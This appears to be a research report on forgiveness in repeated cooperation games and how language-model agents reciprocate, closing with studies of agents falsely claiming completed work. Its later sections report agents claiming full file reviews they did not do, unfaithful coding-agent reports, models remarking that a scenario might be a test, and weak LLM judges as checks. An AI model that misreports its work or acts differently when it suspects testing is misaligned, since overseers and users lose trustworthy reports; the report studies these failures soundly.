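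### A forgiving population that resists invasion

*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studied players who take turns. It included all 26 strategies that a machine with one or two internal states can carry out. In the main case, b was 3, c was 1, each player moved 100 times, and each move had a 5 per cent chance of coming out as its opposite. Players didn't notice their own mistakes. Zagorsky and colleagues started from 10,000 random mixes of the 26 strategies and let the more successful strategies in each mix become more common.

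In 77 per cent of the runs, the population settled on a cooperative mix in which one strategy, Forgiver, made up 82.6 per cent. Forgiver cooperates as long as its partner does. After a defection it defects once, then cooperates again whatever the partner did in the meantime. Two Forgivers recover from an accidental defection in three rounds. Most of the other runs ended with Grim, which cooperates until it sees a defection and then defects forever.

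| Benefit b | Ended in permanent defection | Ended with Grim | Ended in a mix led by Forgiver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 3 | 5% | 18% | 77% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 90% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 93% |

For an endless game with error rate ε, Zagorsky and colleagues prove that permanent defectors can't invade a population of Forgivers if

b/c > (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε).

The threshold for b/c is 2 with no errors and about 2.28 with 5 per cent errors. The error-free threshold agrees with the safe ceiling on g, 1 − c/b. Forgiver cooperates with a permanent defector every other turn, as often as a generous tit-for-tat player with g = 1/2, and the ceiling is one half when b/c = 2. At b = 2 with errors, defectors can invade a population of only Forgivers, and the cooperative mix there also includes tit-for-tat and Grim.

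Unconditional cooperators can invade Forgivers too. In the main case, an unconditional cooperator earns 177.2 per game against a Forgiver, while two Forgivers earn 174.8 each. But the cycle doesn't continue, because a few win-stay, lose-shift players survive by exploiting the unconditional cooperators, which keeps their numbers down. The mix also survived when Zagorsky and colleagues added mutation, though so did Grim. The published version of *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* cautions that this stability is partly due to the short list of strategies. In the simultaneous game with no limit on strategies, no strategy is safe from indirect invasion, in which a harmless newcomer spreads first and lets a harmful one invade.

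Grim is not robust either. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) proves that as games become longer and errors rarer, there is some rival strategy that Grim beats from only an arbitrarily small range of starting mixes of the two. The same is true of permanent defection.

### Strategies written by language models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran a similar contest among strategies that language models had written. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash) each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies under three styles of prompt, 25 of each kind per prompt. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. The scores then determined which types replaced others in a population of 12 agents, until only one type was left. In the noisy versions, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed.

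The table averages the results for the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Each combination had 500 runs.

| Aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents at the start | Noise | Chance of an aggressive takeover if strategy made no difference | Runs that ended all aggressive, average | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 4, 4 | None | 33% | 13% | 2–27% |
| 4, 4, 4 | 10% | 33% | 29% | 14–40% |
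| 8, 2, 2 | None | 67% | 42% | 12–65% |
| 8, 2, 2 | 10% | 67% | 65% | 52–77% |

Without noise, aggressive types took over much less often than chance would predict, even when they started with a majority. When one move in ten went wrong, the results were close to chance, so the cooperative strategies these models wrote evidently lost, on average, most of their advantage over aggressive ones. The population was tiny and had no mutation, so the experiment could not show a cycle. The aggressive strategies did not all defect permanently; those that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote under the plainest prompt cooperated with one another 41 per cent of the time.

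### The best forgiveness level when some partners always defect

An agent's designer may not be able to influence which strategies spread, but may have a rough idea of how many partners are hopeless. The figures in this part are an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose that a share p of partners always defects and that everyone else plays generous tit-for-tat with the same g. A reciprocator's average payoff per round is then

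(1 − p)(b − c)x(g) − pcg,

where x(g) is the cooperation rate between two reciprocators. The first term is what a reciprocator earns from its own kind. The second is what it wastes on defectors. With β = 0, the payoff is highest when

[α + (1 − α)g]² = α(1 − p)(b − c)/(pc).

The table uses b = 3, c = 1 and α = 0.05. Its last column gives the forgiveness level above which defectors would earn more than reciprocators.

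| Share of defectors p | Best g | Reciprocator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Defectors earn more above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Some forgiveness is beneficial even when four in five partners always defect. The best level of forgiveness falls to zero only when defectors make up about 98 per cent of the population. When p is below about 0.18, the formula gives a level above the safe ceiling of 0.65, so the ceiling sets the limit instead. If strategies spread according to payoff, the limit is slightly lower (0.62 at p = 0.1), because reciprocators waste files on defectors and defectors do not.

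A reciprocator loses less by being somewhat too lenient than by being too strict. At p = 0.5, its payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.64 if everyone uses g = 0.10, but only to 0.71 if everyone uses g = 0.46. However, the more lenient setting also raises the defectors' payoff from 0.42 to 0.69, which nearly eliminates the reciprocators' lead. The best level of forgiveness is lower when errors are rarer. At p = 0.5, it falls from 0.28 to 0.13 if α falls from 0.05 to 0.01.

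All these forgiveness levels are best for reciprocators as a group. An agent that forgives bears all the losses from forgiving defectors but shares the benefit of shorter quarrels with its honest partners. If each agent at p = 0.5 chose the level that was best for itself, forgiveness would settle at about 0.16 instead of 0.28.

The calculation assumes that relationships never end, that agents play the same number of rounds with every partner, and that defectors never reform or leave. It also assumes that reciprocators remember only the last move. An agent with a longer memory could soon recognise a permanent defector and stop forgiving it, so the agent could be more generous with everyone else.

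Computer tournaments support the idea of fitting generosity to the population. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports 45,600 tournaments among groups drawn at random from 195 strategies. No strategy did well everywhere. Generosity helped in noisy tournaments, while readiness to retaliate helped when matches were short. Strategies did best when they cooperated about as often as the average player in their tournament.

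### When nobody can tell who defected

Suppose a marketplace pairs agents at random every day and hides their names. An agent can't use tit-for-tat to answer yesterday's defection, because it doesn't know whether it is meeting the same partner again. Economists had found one way to keep cooperation going, called a contagion strategy. An agent that sees any defection starts defecting against everyone, so after a single act of cheating, cooperation eventually ends across the whole market. This threat is enough to deter cheating if every agent is rational, but one agent that always defects will trigger the collapse anyway.

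Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove that no other strategy solves this problem in a large group. They assume that some players are committed defectors and that nobody knows exactly how many. Suppose there are n of them, and that B, a rational player, decides to defect every day as well. The others now see just what they would have seen with n + 1 committed defectors and an honest B. If n and n + 1 are about equally likely, B's decision barely changes what the group can expect to see, so the group can't punish B much for it. Yet B saves c on every day it would otherwise have cooperated. So in any equilibrium, B hardly ever cooperates.

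The number of committed defectors needed to limit cooperation depends on the payoffs. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, and committed defectors are a small share of a very large group. Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound then implies that rational players cooperate in at most about 2/√n of rounds, where n is the expected number of committed defectors. If n is 100, that limit is about 20 per cent, even in a group of a million. If n is 10,000, it is about 2 per cent. If n is three or fewer, the bound is above 100 per cent and doesn't limit cooperation.

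Greater patience doesn't help, since the result holds for every δ. Better information about how many players defected doesn't help either, as long as it doesn't reveal who they were. The result does depend on uncertainty about the number of defectors, because if everyone knew there were exactly three, a fourth would stand out and the group could respond. The proof also requires fairly even matching, so that no cooperator is much more likely than a defector to meet other cooperators. In *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), an earlier draft, Sugaya and Wolitzky note that a community can avoid the problem by splitting into smaller groups, though it gives up some profitable trades.

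If players can recognise one another, each pair can treat its dealings as a separate repeated game, and committed defectors harm only their own partners. This works only if the same pair meets often enough. If an agent expects to trade for 1,000 rounds with a randomly chosen partner each time, deterrence depends on the chance that the same two agents ever meet again. Substituting that chance for δ in the formula for the safe ceiling gives these limits.

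| Agents in the market | Chance that the same pair meets again | Safe ceiling on g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | 0.33 | 0 |

In a market of 2,000, even plain tit-for-tat barely deters cheating. More elaborate strategies can't sustain cooperation in ever-larger groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky's draft shows that, even with known identities, cooperation fails once the group is much larger than the square of the number of rounds a player expects to play.

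Communication can remove this dependence on group size if it identifies who defected. If every agent learned that B had cheated, any agent paired with B next could retaliate, and the ceiling would return to about 0.67. The other agents would also have to recognise that partner's refusal to cooperate as retaliation, or the partner would get a bad reputation too. Under a contagion strategy, agents learn only that somebody defected, not who.

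Names help only if agents use them to penalise defection. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (2022), Sugaya and Wolitzky consider a large population contributing to a public good when some members never contribute. Voluntary provision fails even if the group can reward individual contributors, but it can succeed if the group can penalise those who don't contribute. Agents must also be unable to alter the records of their own actions. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) studies randomly matched players who can add signals to their own records or remove them, and finds that players who expect to stay long enough almost never cooperate.

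## How forgiving present AI agents are

Programmers choose the forgiveness level of generous tit-for-tat, but a language model has no such setting. How it treats a partner who has defected is a by-product of its training, so researchers have to measure it.

*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) reviews early studies that watched models play. In one, a 2024 preprint, Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that moved at random. Llama 3 behaved much like Grim, while the other two kept cooperating even with opponents that defected more than 70 per cent of the time. But if both players cooperate throughout, watching them doesn't show what either would have done after a defection.

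Pal and colleagues instead asked the models directly for the missing moves. They labelled the two moves L and R, told each model that the interaction lasted several rounds, and gave it Axelrod's payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0). They then told it what both players had done in the last round and asked for a single letter, with no explanation. They tested each model 50 times in each possible situation, and the table shows how often it cooperated.

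| Model | First round | Both had cooperated | Only the partner had defected | Only the model had defected | Both had defected | Closest known strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
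| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

Only Llama forgave a partner that had just exploited it, and it did so at a rate of 0.26. With these payoffs, forgiveness is safe up to a rate of 1/3, so Llama was forgiving but not quite exploitable. A partner who cheated it once would gain 2 points and then lose about 2.3 on average.

That margin is thin. With only 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.40, a range that includes the ceiling of 1/3. That ceiling also assumes an endless game. If "several rounds" means ten on average, it drops to 0.26, the same as Llama's rate. Llama was also more lenient after mutual defection than generous tit-for-tat would be, so a permanent defector would average about 2.7 points a round against it, compared with 2.0 against generous tit-for-tat at g = 0.26. Steady cooperation would earn 3.

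It isn't clear that Llama forgave at random in the way the theory intends, either. Pal and colleagues set its temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. The split of 13 to 37 may therefore mean that the two answers were nearly tied and that tiny differences in computation decided between them.

### A zero can still allow recovery

The other four models always retaliated, but some would soon cooperate again. Suppose two copies of the same model are cooperating and one misreads a single move. The next table gives the average number of later rounds in which at least one of them defects. These figures are this report's own calculation from Pal and colleagues' counts, assuming no further errors.

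| Two copies of | What follows | Rounds lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | They take turns defecting | No end |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Both defect until both happen to return together | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | Both defect | No end |
| GPT-5 | They take turns defecting, then both defect once and return | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | One forgives, or they take turns defecting until one does | 2.9 |

GPT-5 never forgave immediately, but it recovered almost as quickly as Llama, partly because it defected again in about half of the trials where it had just exploited its partner. Defecting again restores cooperation here, as it does for win-stay, lose-shift.

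The strategy behind Claude's result, called Forgiver, recovered from mistakes in three rounds in Zagorsky and colleagues' simulations, where players took turns. But Pal and colleagues' prompt has both players choose at once, so after a mistake each copy returns to cooperation just as the other retaliates, until another error breaks the pattern.

### Game length and stakes

An agent should be less forgiving in a shorter game. With Axelrod's payoffs, the safe ceiling on forgiveness is 0.33 when the game has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round, 0.26 at 10 per cent and 0.17 at 20 per cent. At 50 per cent, even plain tit-for-tat can't deter cheating.

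Pal and colleagues added a line to the prompt giving each of these four chances in turn. Llama stopped forgiving altogether and played something close to Grim in every version, even at 1 per cent. It evidently reacted to the mention of an ending, regardless of how likely the ending was. Claude played Forgiver every time. At a 50 per cent chance of ending, each of a million randomly generated opponents would earn more against Claude's strategy than that strategy earns against a copy of itself. GPT-5 adjusted in the expected direction. After exploiting its partner, it cooperated 43 times out of 50 when the chance of ending was 1 per cent, but only 9 times out of 50 when it was 50 per cent.

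The payoffs were equivalent to those of a donation game with a benefit of 10 and a cost raised one point at a time.

| Cost of cooperating | Safe ceiling, 1 − c/b | Llama's cooperation rate after only the partner defected | GPT-5's cooperation rate after both defected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
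| 9 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

GPT-5 became less forgiving as the cost of cooperating rose. Llama's forgiveness fell, rose again and then stayed near a third, even as the ceiling dropped below that level. Claude used Forgiver at every cost in the table, although defectors can exploit that strategy once the cost exceeds half the benefit. At a cost of 9, about 89 per cent of random opponents would do better against Forgiver than Forgiver does against itself.

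### What one sentence can do

Pal and colleagues also tested nine short additions to the original prompt. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated after its partner alone had defected.

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
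| "Play like a pro." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | 0 | 48 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | 50 | 2 | 50 | 30 | 4 |
| "Be a saint." | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

When asked to maximise points, Claude defected in every situation, including the first round, and Gemini and GPT-4o did nearly the same. This request added no information about the game, because it was already in the prompt that the final reward was the total number of points. Four of the five models always or almost always defected when asked to get more points than the other agent, and all five did when asked to exploit the other agent.

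A model's forgiveness level therefore means little without the prompt. GPT-4o's ranged from 0 to 1 depending on a few words. The ranking of models also changed. Llama was the most forgiving with no added sentence and the least forgiving when asked to be a saint. A firm's purchasing agent will probably have pages of instructions, some about getting a good price, so we can't infer its g from a table made with a different prompt.

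The neutral labels L and R have a similar drawback. They keep loaded words out of the experiment, but a working agent can encounter such words in invoices and complaints. The experiment also involved no money and always treated the prompt's account of the last round as true, so it didn't test how models respond when a reported defection may not have happened or an apparently good move may be forged.

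Some of this leniency may be habitual cooperation rather than reciprocity, and the two can look the same until a partner exploits the habit. When Pal and colleagues described a single game with no further interaction, Llama still cooperated 50 times out of 50, while Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never did. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that whether partners changed also made little difference to how often several small models cooperated. People cooperated in 56.1 per cent of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. The largest drop for any model was from 93 to 88 per cent, and some models cooperated more with changing partners.

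### Longer memories

A model's forgiveness changes again when it sees more than one past round. When Pal and colleagues showed Llama the last two rounds, it overlooked a defection 38 times out of 50 if both players had cooperated the round before, but never if the partner had defected alone twice in a row. This resembles tit-for-two-tats. GPT-5 forgave a defection 46 times out of 50 if it had exploited the partner the round before, much as contrite tit-for-tat would. Claude became harsher, defecting even after a round of mutual cooperation if the partner had exploited it the round before.

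Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested much longer histories. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. They saw between 0 and 80 past rounds. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of seven open-weight models and four games.

The effect was much less general in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92.1 per cent with two visible rounds to 20.6 per cent with 80, and Mistral-7B's fell from 96.9 to 85.3 per cent. The other five models stayed at or very near 100 per cent. Since those five rarely encountered a defection, their results are weak evidence of how they would have responded to one.

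Where cooperation did decline, Liu and colleagues traced the decline to the contents of the history. In a game about trust, they kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. A model has a reason to retaliate for as long as an old defection stays in its prompt. Shortening the history therefore acts as a kind of forgiveness, but it also lets a partner that defected wait until its record disappears.

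Reasoning often reduced cooperation. In the game where the difference was greatest, Llama 3.3 70B with 80 rounds visible cooperated every time when it gave only its decision, but 6.9 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. Training could reverse the decline, however. After Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a different game, its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with 80 rounds visible rose from 85.3 to 100 per cent.

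### When moves go wrong

Few experiments have added errors to games between language models. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, reversed 10 per cent of moves in 30-round games between copies of Gemma 3 12B. After mutual defection, a model with neutral instructions returned to cooperation 9 per cent of the time, or 22 per cent if the players could exchange messages. If each player returned independently at the 9 per cent rate, both would do so in the same round less than 1 per cent of the time.

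In one game without messages, a player defected in round six to test its partner. After that, each player retaliated as the other tried to cooperate. By round 20 both had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected until the end. This was the same model that cooperated in every round of Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma whenever it could see any history. The prompts differed, so errors may not fully explain the difference, but cooperating in every round of an error-free game is poor evidence of forgiveness.

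Warning an AI agent about possible errors can make it more forgiving. Pal and colleagues describe an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 refused to cooperate again after one defection, but became willing to when the prompt said that the other player could make mistakes.

Experimenters can also introduce errors accidentally. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) counts a reply as a defection if the software can't interpret it after one retry. The rule is a reasonable default, but it makes a model that formats its answers badly look hostile, both to its partner and to the experimenter.

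### Comparing more models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models and 38 games. Its reciprocity figures combine results from the cooperation games, which include several versions of the prisoner's dilemma and some group games. The table shows how often six of the models cooperated, depending on the opponent's last move.

| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | Difference in percentage points |
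| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 62 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −8 |

In an endless donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a partner gains from cooperating only if this difference exceeds 33 points. The first four models are well above that threshold and could forgive far more than they do while still making cooperation worthwhile. A partner gains almost nothing by cooperating with GPT-5 Mini and does better by defecting against Llama.

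Llama's forgiveness rate in the 25-model study is close to the 26 per cent that Pal and colleagues found, but the rest of its behaviour is very different. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. The 25-model study set the temperature to 1, showed the whole history and announced the number of rounds, and any of these could explain the difference.

The rates in the third column are low partly because some opponents were programs that always defected, and refusing to forgive them was sensible. The averages also combine cases where the model itself had just defected with cases where it hadn't, and in Pal and colleagues' results, whether it had just defected made a large difference. The newest models in the study played each fixed opponent only once per game.

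Overall cooperation can differ greatly between model generations. It fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. A firm that replaces its agent's model with a newer one may therefore change how the agent treats every trading partner, even if the instructions stay the same.

An opponent's stated reputation also affects how much models cooperate. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, labelled opponents as cooperative, competitive or unknown before a 20-round game. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated in 58.5 per cent of rounds with opponents who had a good reputation and 33.4 per cent with those who had a bad one. The label affected GPT-4o's cooperation almost as much as the opponent's actual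 play did. Reputation and strategy remained the main influences on cooperation in the newer Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2.

### Cooperation with apparent copies

Two firms may well run the same model, and a model may treat a copy of itself differently from a stranger. It may favour the copy, or it may take into account that copies given the same problem are likely to reach the same answer. If an agent expects its copy to make the same choice it does, it expects either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so cooperation is the better choice even in a single round.

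In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel tried to separate these explanations using more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. When the other agent's choices would match its own, a model cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of itself. This suggests that expected similarity of behaviour, not identity, caused the cooperation. The models also differed markedly in how forgiving they were, and some responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational.

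Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, got a less clear-cut result with newer models. They had GPT Sol 5.6, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 choose how to split paid tasks with another agent. Any agent that ran out of credits would shut down. This measures generosity more than forgiveness, since the other agent had done nothing that needed forgiving.

GPT Sol often accepted shutdown to give 10,000 credits to an agent described as its "continuation". It almost never did so for a "fork", although the rest of the description was identical, so expected similarity can't explain the difference. When the prompt said that future partners would see its choices, GPT Sol became more generous with credits and tasks, as a reciprocator would. Claude Fable was generous to nearly everyone whether or not its choices were public.

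Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can still alter these models' behaviour dramatically, so the results may not carry over to other settings. The models also sometimes remarked that the situation might be a test, GLM in 19 per cent of a sample of ordinary trials and Claude Fable in 4 per cent. Testing an agent in several situations like those it will face helps somewhat. Za and colleagues used five to ten such scenarios per model and could predict about half of the variation in the model's decisions in new scenarios.

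## Forged evidence of good conduct

Most of those experiments gave each model a true account of its partner's last move. A purchasing agent can judge only from the file itself and what its partner says about it, and the partner may gain by misleading the agent.

### The safe ceiling with misread moves

Without errors, sending a good file today raises B's chance of getting tomorrow's by 1 − g, and deterring B requires c ≤ δ(1 − g)b. With errors, A cooperates with probability 1 − α(1 − g) after B cooperates and β + (1 − β)g after B defects. The difference shrinks to (1 − g)(1 − α − β), so the condition becomes

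c ≤ δb(1 − g)(1 − α − β).

Solving for g gives the safe ceiling:

g = 1 − c/[δb(1 − α − β)].

The two error rates affect deterrence here only through their sum, so raising the false-alarm rate weakens deterrence as much as raising the missed-defection rate by the same amount. The table uses b = 3, c = 1 and α = 0.05. Its last column shows what B gains or loses by defecting once against an agent with g = 1/3 in an endless game.

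| Missed defection rate β | Ceiling at δ = 1 | Ceiling at δ = 0.9 | B's net gain from one defection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.61 | −0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.56 | −0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.43 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | None | 0.30 |

As β rises, the ceiling falls slowly at first and then quickly. In an endless game, it reaches zero when β is about 0.62. Beyond that point even plain tit-for-tat fails, because A's responses to good and bad conduct differ too little to make B's work worthwhile. Cooperation can withstand worse evidence when trades are more valuable. With b = 10, the ceiling stays above zero until β reaches 0.85.

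A can't estimate β from its own log, because a missed defection looks like cooperation there. Suppose the log shows B defecting on 5 per cent of days. This could happen if B were entirely honest and α were 0.05, or if B defected on 8 per cent of days, α were 0.02 and β were 0.6. To tell these cases apart, A needs some evidence that B did not supply.

### When B can choose to forge

Forgery lets B pay for a higher β. Let f be the cost of forging evidence for one file, and let β* be the missed defection rate for defections that come with forged evidence. A forger saves the cost of the work but pays for the forgery, so it saves c − f. Deterring it requires

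δb(1 − g)(1 − α − β*) ≥ c − f.

The earlier condition, with the ordinary β, still applies to plain defection. The next table shows the lowest forging cost at which forgery stops being profitable in an endless game with the same payoffs and α.

| Share of forgeries that pass, β* | g = 0 | g = 1/3 | g = 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
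| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, forged evidence passes as often as honest work does, so A's response gives B no reason to be honest, however forgiving A is. B will do the work only if forging the evidence would take at least as much effort.

Easy forgery can defeat a rule that A has tuned to accidents. Suppose A tests its software on crashed exports and half-finished files, and finds that α = 0.05 and β = 0.1. The ceiling on g is then 0.61, so A cautiously sets g to 0.5. Plain defection would gain B 1 but lose it 1.28 in the next round. Then B finds a tool that writes plausible freshness certificates, 60 per cent of which pass. Each certificate reduces B's payoff by 0.05, so defecting with one gains B 0.95 and loses it only 0.53. If B forges every day, it averages 2.35 a round instead of the 1.93 it would get from honest work, while A loses 0.80 a round.

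A could switch to plain tit-for-tat, which would be just enough to deter this forger. But then two honest agents with A's original error rates would cooperate in only 67 per cent of rounds, compared with 96 per cent at g = 0.5. Each would earn 1.33 a round instead of 1.91.

### False reports of finished work

An AI agent can forge evidence by writing one sentence, such as a false statement that it has checked every delivery time. Writing the sentence takes almost no effort, however long the checking would have taken. Several studies from 2026 measured how often agents make such false statements. The studies didn't have to establish that the agents intended to deceive, and neither does A, because a false report that A believes raises β whatever the reason for it.

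*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on file-review jobs, such as auditing security and deciding whether to release software. All the files fitted into each model's context window, and the prompts put no pressure on the models to lie. A file counted as opened if the agent's tools had returned even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything. In another 27.5 per cent, it didn't mention the unopened files.

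The table shows results for six of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
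| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for agents that opened everything. Requiring agents to delegate to subagents increased the number of files opened, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding jobs because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates probably overstate the problem for easy work.

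False reports are also common in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them. Of 339 such claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted, about 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved, often when the agent had done some real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with a challenged report, so a false report can take up the user's time as well as leave work undone.

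Two other studies found the same problem outside a benchmark. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported, and 10.3 per cent of those reports involved an agent misstating what it had done. People who post about failures aren't a random sample of users, so this figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often agents misreport overall. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran agents with their own email accounts and file systems for two weeks, and saw agents report deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

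It is less clear why agents do this, since a deployed agent doesn't obviously benefit from the saving c − f. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, so models learn to claim completion when the work takes a lot of effort. They did not test this, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI then trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

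Some newer models may be more honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim it has completed a task. But a model's measured rate of dishonesty depends heavily on the test. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarised an earlier Anthropic system card, Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Smyth and colleagues tested Fable 5, it falsely claimed a full review in 39 per cent of its runs.

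### What better evidence does to the ceiling

An agent may be less likely to report success falsely when the other side can check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight families of models. When agents failed a task, they told the customer they had succeeded in 45 per cent of airline cases, 47 per cent of retail cases and only 3 per cent of telecoms cases. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the service independently. The tasks differed in other ways, and Advani cautions that more settings where the customer can check are needed to show that checking caused the difference.

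A second language model is not always an adequate check. Advani tested five models as judges of which conversations had really succeeded. The best achieved an AUROC of 0.65, meaning that it rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one 65 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. For a judge with an ordinary trade-off between its two kinds of error, this limits 1 − α − β to at most about 0.30. With b = 3 and c = 1, this value must be at least one third for A to deter defection, so A could not deter it at all by relying on such a judge. The judges also tended to treat confident closing language as a sign of success, and a forger can easily supply such language.

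Those judges included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old. Yang and colleagues used the much newer GPT-6 Astra and let it read the record of the agent's work as well as the report. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it missed 40 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the faithful ones. Their FaithDetector used the same model but guided it with patterns they had found in earlier false reports. It missed 13 per cent and wrongly flagged 2 per cent.

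The next table applies the ceiling formula to these rates, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 1. In the first three rows, A believes whatever the agent reports, and α is 0.05.

| A's evidence | Missed defection rate β | Safe ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports of file reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | 0.80 | None |
| Reports of airline tasks (Advani) | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Reports of telecoms tasks that the customer can check (Advani) | 0.03 | 0.64 |
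| Claims checked by GPT-6 Astra without guidance (Yang and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
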